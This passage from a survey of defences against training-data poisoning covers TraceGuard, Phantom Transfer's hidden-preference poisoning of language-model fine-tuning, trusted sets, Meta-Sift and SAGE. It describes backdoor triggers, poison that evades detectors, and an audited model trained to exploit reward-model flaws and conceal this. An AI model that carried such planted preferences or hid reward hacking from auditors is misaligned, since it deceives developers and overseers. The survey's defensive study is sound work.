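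Unlike the models in cross-validation, CLIP has not learned to link yellow squares with speed limits, so most of the photograph's neighbours should be ordinary stop signs. But if the adversary had poisoned most of the similar pictures, their false captions would make one another look correct, as in cross-validation.

TraceGuard also makes the comparison in the opposite direction, by finding pairs with similar captions and comparing their images. Two other measures capture further mismatches between the neighbours of an image and those of its caption. The last two measures concern repeated phrases. One records how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole corpus, and the other records how much neighbour support rises when the program deletes a phrase from the caption. A phrase that an adversary has attached to many unrelated images may score highly on both, but legitimate captions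 also repeat phrases.

No single measure found every attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, one measure caught 90% of the poisoned pairs in one attack, but against another attack even the best measure caught only 28%. TraceGuard therefore combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%:

$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\left[r_v(i) \geq 0.9\right]$$

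Here $r_v(i)$ is the position of pair $i$ in ranking $v$, from 0 for the least suspicious to 1 for the most. A clean pair with an unusual picture may come near the top of one ranking, but a poisoned pair is more likely to come near the top of several. Averaging the six measures worked much worse than the full method. In five tests, averaging left attack success rates between 24% and 100%, while the full method left at most 3.2%.

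Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, TraceGuard doesn't need an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. It looks for a cut-off between pairs with high counts and the rest. It may then replace the pairs above the cut-off with a more clearly defined set, such as all pairs containing a suspicious phrase that is uncommon elsewhere.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attack, data and model. Its average recall was 98.4% and its average false positive rate was 5.4%. They also tested a pointwise check called CLIPScore, which compares each image only with its own caption. CLIPScore caught more than 90% of the poisoned pairs in six of the 19 cases but none in two others, and its average recall was 36.5%. After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 cases. One of these is little evidence that the filter works, because that attack had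 succeeded only 0.02% of the time without any filter.

A false positive rate of 5.4% can still mean low precision when poison is rare. In a corpus of 100,000 pairs with 300 poisoned ones, a filter with TraceGuard's average rates would remove about 295 poisoned pairs and 5,400 good ones, so only about 5% of the removals would be correct.

### Where TraceGuard breaks down

High recall did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of them lowered it to 1.6%, so the few it missed were enough to keep the attack working.

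Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against adversaries who knew how it worked. In one test, recall fell to 12.67%, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another, recall fell to 1%, but hiding the poison this well also lowered the attack's undefended success rate from 87% to 8%. The trade-off that Qi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 therefore protected the developer in the second test but not fully in the first.

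In Li and colleagues' tests of one attack, TraceGuard also missed the poisoned pairs at all four poisoning rates they tried below 5%. Its flexible cut-off was a clear advantage at 20%, where the attack succeeded 4% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering, compared with 98% after a filter that always removed 5% of the data.

TraceGuard also removed data from corpora that contained no poison, so the developer can't treat a removal as evidence of an attack. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from corpora with a single source and 20% from a mixture of sources. This is partly because, when no cut-off meets the conditions, TraceGuard uses the smallest one on its list instead of removing nothing. A mixture also contains genuine groups, each with its own phrases and kinds of picture, and TraceGuard may mistake one of these for poison.

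### A dataset with no clean majority

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack on fine-tuning data that gives a language model a hidden preference for a person, a country or a religion. They filtered the poisoned data with four detectors that used representations from a public sentence encoder, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained. One detector, isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits.

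The table shows how often the model named the attacker's target when asked roughly 50 differently worded questions about its favourite leader, country or religion. The first column of figures is a control in which the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
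| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

None of the detectors stopped the attack. The average was 60% after random removal and between 50% and 63% after removal with the four detectors. Activation clustering had the lowest average. This may reflect a small effect, but with about 50 questions, chance alone can easily move a single figure by seven points.

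The comparison is unfair to the detectors because these datasets were entirely poisoned. All four detectors treat most of the data as normal, so the examples they kept were poisoned too. The results therefore don't show whether the detectors could find poisoned examples in a mostly clean dataset.

Draganov and colleagues also tried filters that had outside information, and most of these did little better. One compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset and flagged at most 5.4% of the poisoned examples. Another, a language model given a full description of the attack, flagged at most 5.8%. The researchers then trained a classifier on known examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison. It picked the right class about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it reduced mentions of Stalin to 0%, but the other three targets still came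 up in 34% to 56% of answers. A trusted set could repair many of the methods in earlier sections, but it may not help much when clean and poisoned examples differ this little.

A description of the attack can be enough to identify the bad examples when the hidden pattern is explicit. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks that Davies and colleagues had used against fine-tuning services, replacing the harmful questions with harmless ones. In each dataset, a language model given the hidden code removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

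### The number or the share of poisoned examples

In a smaller experiment by Draganov and colleagues, the attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so the poisoned share determined the attack's success. Souly and colleagues had instead found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

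The results may disagree because the two attacks teach different kinds of behaviour. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended on a trigger that clean text almost never contains, so more clean text taught the model nothing about it. A general preference affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, and clean examples can move those answers back towards normal. Neither group tested this explanation, and the finding that the share of poisoned data matters comes from one model, one target and at most 10,000 training examples.

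If the explanation is right, clustering has difficulty detecting both kinds of attack. A backdoor with a rare trigger can work with too few poisoned examples to form a noticeable group, while instilling a general preference may require poisoning so much of the data that the poisoned examples are no longer unusual. The older detectors did best against image backdoors whose poisoned examples made up a moderate share of a class.

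### Finding out what a dataset teaches

A developer can also look for bad data by auditing a model, which means investigating what it has learned. An auditor who finds a suspicious behaviour knows what to search for in the training data. Asking the model direct questions exposed Draganov and colleagues' ordinary attack in 100% of trials, with a 30% false alarm rate on a clean model. This method was much less effective when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

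In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model and datasets so that other researchers can test auditing techniques on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

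Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone trains on it. They studied Dolci, an open collection of human-preference-style data in which each prompt has a chosen reply and a rejected one. They ask what a model would learn from these choices, correct or not, whereas Yeh and Li's cleaning methods look for pairs in which the wrong reply was chosen.

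They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representation of a text into many separate features. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a refusal or a discussion of scripture. The method has four main steps:

1. Group the features that tend to appear together, so that each group stands for a concept.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts in their two replies, ignoring which reply was chosen.
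3. For each pair, measure how much more a concept appears in the chosen reply than in the rejected one.
4. Compare the average of this measure inside each group of pairs with the average outside it.

The comparison for concept $m$ and group of pairs $B_k$ is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

Here $u_{i,m}$ is the share of the concept's features that appear only in the chosen reply, minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. Suppose the concept is refusal and the group contains dangerous requests. If the average is −0.30 inside the group and +0.05 outside it, the difference is −0.35, which means that the chosen replies to dangerous requests tend to be the ones that comply. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen replies may, for example, be longer in general and so contain more features of every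 kind.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its replies before and after. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes across concepts. A second version of the method groups pairs by their prompts instead to find behaviours that appear only with certain requests. Its predictions accounted for 58% of the variation, probably because many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data.

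The method found examples in Dolci that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. After training on Dolci, models refused fewer harmful requests, as predicted. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so the data seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general. The second version found groups of pairs that rewarded flattery in answers about physics and fake web links in answers on sensitive subjects. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with many of these pairs individually but still object to the habit they teach together.

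Removing such a group may not prevent the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues filtered one kind of objectionable fan fiction out of their preference data, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour from an earlier dataset and that related examples strengthened it.

The experiments did not test the method as a detector of deliberate poisoning. In one, traits such as overconfidence were planted in 5% of the training data, but only to compare ways of suppressing a known trait. A few hundred documents with a meaningless trigger might match none of the named concepts and would barely change an average. The comparison could also miss a trait that is equally strong in every part of the dataset. If the chosen replies favour one country by the same amount in every group, the difference between the inside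 and outside averages is zero.

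## What should be done with the examples that are flagged?

A filter can find almost every poisoned example and still remove mostly good ones. Suppose a developer has a million image-text pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter with the average rates that Li and colleagues report for TraceGuard, 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate. The filter removes 984 poisoned pairs and about 53,900 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the pairs it removes are poisoned. The other 16 poisoned pairs stay in the data.

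### The arithmetic of rare poisons

If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies the same two rates to a million examples.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned removed | Good removed | Precision | Poisoned kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,200 | 51,300 | 49% | 800 |
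| 10,000 | 9,840 | 53,460 | 16% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 984 | 53,946 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 100 | 98 | 53,995 | 0.2% | 2 |

The number of good examples removed hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the data is good in every row. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the removals to be correct. The lower rows may also overstate how many poisoned examples are removed, since TraceGuard's recall could be lower when poison is this rare.

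A developer with a million examples could easily do without 54,000 chosen at random, but a filter tends to remove unusual ones. It would also take people about 460 hours to check the removed examples at 30 seconds each, and only one in every 56 would be poisoned.

Whether the 16 remaining examples matter depends on the attack. The language-model backdoor that needed more than 100 documents would probably fail with 16. But the few poisoned pairs that TraceGuard missed in one test were enough to keep an attack working.

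### Repairing accidents and removing attacks

An example with an accidental error is often worth repairing because the example itself is useful. When the bad examples come from an attack, the developer's main aim is to remove the whole coordinated group, including those the filter missed.

Deleting flagged examples is the simplest response and can serve both purposes, but it may achieve little. *CleanML* (2019), a study of how data cleaning affects classifiers, found that cleaning up outliers usually made no significant difference to accuracy, including in 69% of the tests with decision trees. The study attributes this to outlier detectors flagging ordinary points and missing real outliers.

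Relabelling corrects a flagged example's label and keeps the example in the training set. If an annotator has marked a stop sign "speed limit", changing the label to "stop" gives the model another good example. The same correction would help against the yellow-square attack, because the model would learn that a stop sign with a yellow square is still a stop sign. This doesn't help against a clean-label poison, whose label is already right, and an automatic correction could make that label wrong. Relabelling also can't fix other faults, such as the vague prompts that Yeh and Li found in preference data.

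A developer who is unsure about a flagged example can reduce its weight by multiplying its loss by a number between 0 and 1. A good but unusual example then still has some influence. This can work well for random errors. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested MW-Net, a method that learns the weights using 100 trusted images. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, MW-Net raised accuracy from 70% to 91%. Weighting is riskier against a backdoor. A thousand poisoned examples at a tenth of their normal weight may affect the model about as much as a hundred at full weight, which could be enough to create the backdoor.

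Human review works much better for wrong labels than for altered images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and built 16 datasets, one per attack, each with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Three inspectors checked each dataset, looking at every image with its label and judging whether it was clean.

| What the attack changed | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
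|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% |
| Labels and images | 11% |
| Images only | more than 86% |

When the labels were correct, the inspectors did little better than chance. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90% of the bad ones. The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might notice more in larger photographs.

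Tracing flagged examples to their source can make up for a filter's low precision. Suppose one contributor supplied 2,000 of the million pairs in the opening example, including all 1,000 poisoned ones. The filter would flag about 1,040 of their pairs, or 52%, compared with about 5% for everyone else. The developer could then set aside everything from that contributor, which would also remove the 16 poisoned pairs the filter missed. An adversary could avoid this by spreading the poison over hundreds of accounts. An honest contributor with unusual data may also have a high share of pairs flagged, and Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof of malicious intent.

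The developer usually doesn't know at first whether the flagged examples are accidents or an attack. A sensible first step is to check a sample for anything the examples share, such as a phrase, a visual detail, a source or an upload date. If they share nothing, the developer can correct them one by one. If they share something, the developer should search the whole dataset for it, because the filter may have missed other examples with the same feature.

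### What gets lost with the bad data

The good examples that a filter removes may come mainly from particular people or situations. *Beyond the Model* (2026) studied filters for hospital records. Filters that worked on whole records disproportionately removed patients whom staff had monitored intermittently, and predictions of mortality got worse. How often staff measure a patient depends partly on how ill the patient is, so the gaps in a record carry information. A filter that helped with one prediction could also harm another.

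That study did not test clustering or cross-validation. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) is closer to these methods because its filter looks for examples that a model is likely to memorise, although it does so to protect privacy. The researchers used handwritten digits in two classes, even and odd, and coloured them so that each class had a majority and a minority colour. The filter marked more minority-colour digits for removal, and the model then performed worse on the minority groups.

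To see why, the researchers trained a model without the filter and measured how much it revealed about a single test example in its training data. When three-quarters of each class had the majority colour, the measure was 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one. They consider the filter's bias partly a matter of definition. A model can learn about a common example from others like it, but has to memorise more about a rare one, so any filter that targets memorised examples will tend to remove rare ones.

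Text filters can be uneven too. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared ways of removing harmful content from pretraining data. All the filters based on rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. These filters target harmful content, so the finding doesn't show that global methods have the same bias.

*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* examined the records that common error detectors flagged in five datasets. Missing values were more common among historically disadvantaged groups, but poor data quality in general was not. A developer therefore has to count how many examples each group loses.

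A count of the rare examples that a filter rejects can be misleading. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examined whether a filter for pose annotations, in a project on construction robots, removed rare poses more often than common ones. A control test with noise showed that the obvious audit, counting the rare poses among the rejected annotations, was unreliable. Other measurements did support the conclusion that the filter was selective.

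Removing bad data can itself lower ordinary performance, so a drop doesn't prove that a filter removed valuable good data. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 88% to 74% after TraceGuard's filtering. It fell to 71% when the researchers instead removed the same number of pairs using their knowledge of which ones were poisoned. The poisoned pairs looked plausible, and the model had probably learned something useful from them.

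### How clean a trusted set has to be

A developer can avoid some of these problems with a trusted set, a small collection of examples whose status somebody has independently verified. The set provides evidence of what good examples look like that doesn't depend on the suspect data. CCA-UD and LFPD both rely on one, as do many methods for repairing a model after training.

Zeng and colleagues tested how five defences perform when a few bad examples get into the trusted set. The Frequency Detector looks for poisoned images, and MNTD tests whether a trained network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove a backdoor by using trusted images to train the network to ignore triggers. The fifth defence was MW-Net.

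| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Bad examples in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.1% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Detection score (guessing gives 50%) | 99.9% | 62.8% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
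| MW-Net | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

All five defences got worse, and a single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector useless. Contamination was below 1% only in the test of I-BAU and ranged from 1% to 20% in the others, although the paper's abstract puts it at less than 1%. MW-Net was the least sensitive to contamination and was still more accurate than training without a defence, which reached 70%.

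Drawing a trusted set at random from the suspect data is dangerous. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no poison, and a set of 1,000 has almost no chance. Having people review the 100 examples would raise the 37% only to about 42% if they missed 86% of the poisoned ones.

### Searching for a clean subset

A developer could also build a trusted set from the examples that a filter ranks as least suspicious, but that set may itself contain poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues tried five such filters on CIFAR-10, and many of the resulting sets contained more poisoned examples than a random choice would have. In the worst case, all 100 images that a filter chose from the attacked class were poisoned, although 90% of that class was clean.

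Their own method, Meta-Sift, is a form of cross-validation in which the program searches for the split instead of making it at random. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. The program therefore looks for a training part $B$ that makes the loss on everything else as high as possible:

$$\max_{B} \sum_{i \notin B} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta_B}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

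Here $\Theta_B$ are the parameters that the model learns from $B$. The part $B$ must contain at least half of the data, with the same number of examples from each class. Random folds spread the poisoned examples over every training set, but the best split should put all of them in the part that the model doesn't train on.

Trying every split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in $B$. A small second network computes the weights from the examples' losses, and Meta-Sift adjusts both networks during a short training run. It repeats this with several pairs of networks, using randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the trusted set.

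On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in each of the 12 attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU worked about as well with these sets as with sets known to be clean. Across the attacks tested, the method could reliably select only about 5% of the data, which is too little to train a good model on. It also assumes that fewer than half of the examples in each class are poisoned.

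### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

A trusted set can also contain examples that an investigator has confirmed as poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use 20 clean images from CIFAR-10, two from each class, and just two poisoned ones. The method compares every other image with these 22 and takes a weighted vote:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

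Here $G$ is the verified set, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the representations of images $i$ and $j$. A larger $\tau$ gives more influence to the closest matches. The method removes image $i$ if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose the poisoned images are all labelled "dog" and $\tau$ is 13, close to a value that Han and colleagues obtained in training. A suspect image with that label has a similarity of 0.9 to each verified poison, 0.8 to each of the two verified clean dogs, and 0.3 to the 18 other clean images. Its score is 0.78, so the method removes it. If its similarities to the poisons and the clean dogs were swapped, it would score 0.21 and the method would keep it.

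If the verified set contained no clean dogs, the second dog would score 0.99, because the poisoned dogs would be the only images like it. So the clean examples need to cover every class. In one comparison, Han and colleagues found that SAGE removed about 180 to 220 good images with a balanced verified set, but 1,500 to 2,200 with one drawn at random.

The representations come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, using the same kind of vote. They had only 22 verified images, and a detector trained on those in the usual way would have memorised them.

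They tested SAGE mainly on clean-label attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. In nine settings with 500 poisoned images, it found at least 480 on average and removed no more than 2% of the training data. Attacks succeeded 15% to 100% of the time without a defence and at most 5% of the time with SAGE. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were good, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. At these rates, precision on a million examples with 1,000 poisoned ones would be roughly 9% to 15%, which is much better than in the opening example but still low.

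SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more.

The main practical difficulty is finding the first two confirmed poisons. A developer who has no reason to suspect an attack won't have any, and inspectors miss most clean-label poisons. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when an investigation has already found a few. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned.

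### How to judge a filter

After filtering, the developer should train a new model and measure its ordinary accuracy as well as its attack success rate. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, a detector called FLARE lowered the attack success rate to about 10% or less. But it discarded so much data that accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

Cleaning can also make accuracy harder to interpret. Cleanlab's *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits* points out that some users correct their training data and see no improvement on the test set, because the corrected training data now differs from the test data. If the test data also contains errors, the developer has to correct those too. Cleanlab recommends doing this by hand, since a program's mistakes there would distort the evaluation. In its example, the software flagged 25 of 134 student grades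 in a test set as possible errors, so correcting them all automatically would have changed almost a fifth of the grades used for evaluation. Cleanlab also advises comparing models only on the same version of the test data.

A useful control is to remove the same number of examples at random. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time after random removal, compared with 4% after removal with TraceGuard, so the choice of examples mattered.

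The same control would help explain a result in Han and colleagues' study. SAGE and another defence, EPIC, each lowered the success rate of one attack from 95% to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, 480 of them poisoned. EPIC removed about 20,200, only 60 of them poisoned, whereas removing that many at random would have caught about 200. EPIC was therefore worse than chance at finding poisoned images, and the attack may have failed mainly because EPIC discarded 40% of the training data.

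Chance can also affect the result of a single training run. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after random removal averaged 28% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A filter that beat random removal by 20 points in one such run might not be any better than random removal.

Running the filter on data without poison shows how much clean data it removes, which was at least 5% for TraceGuard.

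The developer should also vary the amount of poison while keeping everything else the same. SAGE found at least 96% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of CIFAR-10, and about 50% when they made up 0.25% of Tiny ImageNet. The images, the number of classes and the model also differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lower poison rate caused the drop.

The hardest test is an attacker who knows how the filter works. Zeng and colleagues tried two such attacks on Meta-Sift. In one, they altered the poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data would accept them. In the other, they altered the images so that Meta-Sift's own networks would give them high weights. Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 clean images in both cases. Other adaptive attacks may succeed, and they leave open whether a practical one exists.

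Han and colleagues did not run such a test. They argue that an adversary would not know which examples the developer had verified and might not have access to the network that supplies the representations. But they acknowledge that, even without that knowledge or access, an adversary could make the poisoned examples less like one another. This might weaken the attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

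### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists cleaning the training set as a defence against poisoning, but cautions that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult. It also describes a check for web data that doesn't require comparing examples. The dataset's publisher releases a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and developers check that the files they download have the same hashes.

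Checking downloaded files against the publisher's hashes would stop an attack that Carlini and colleagues showed to be practical. Han and colleagues recount that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million image-text pairs, by buying expired web domains that the dataset linked to. Hashes don't help if the files were already poisoned when the publisher computed them.

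Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against outsiders who try to change the systems' behavior. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is an attack on the training data. The article sets no minimum recall and no limit on how much good data a filter may remove, so companies have to decide which measures are appropriate.
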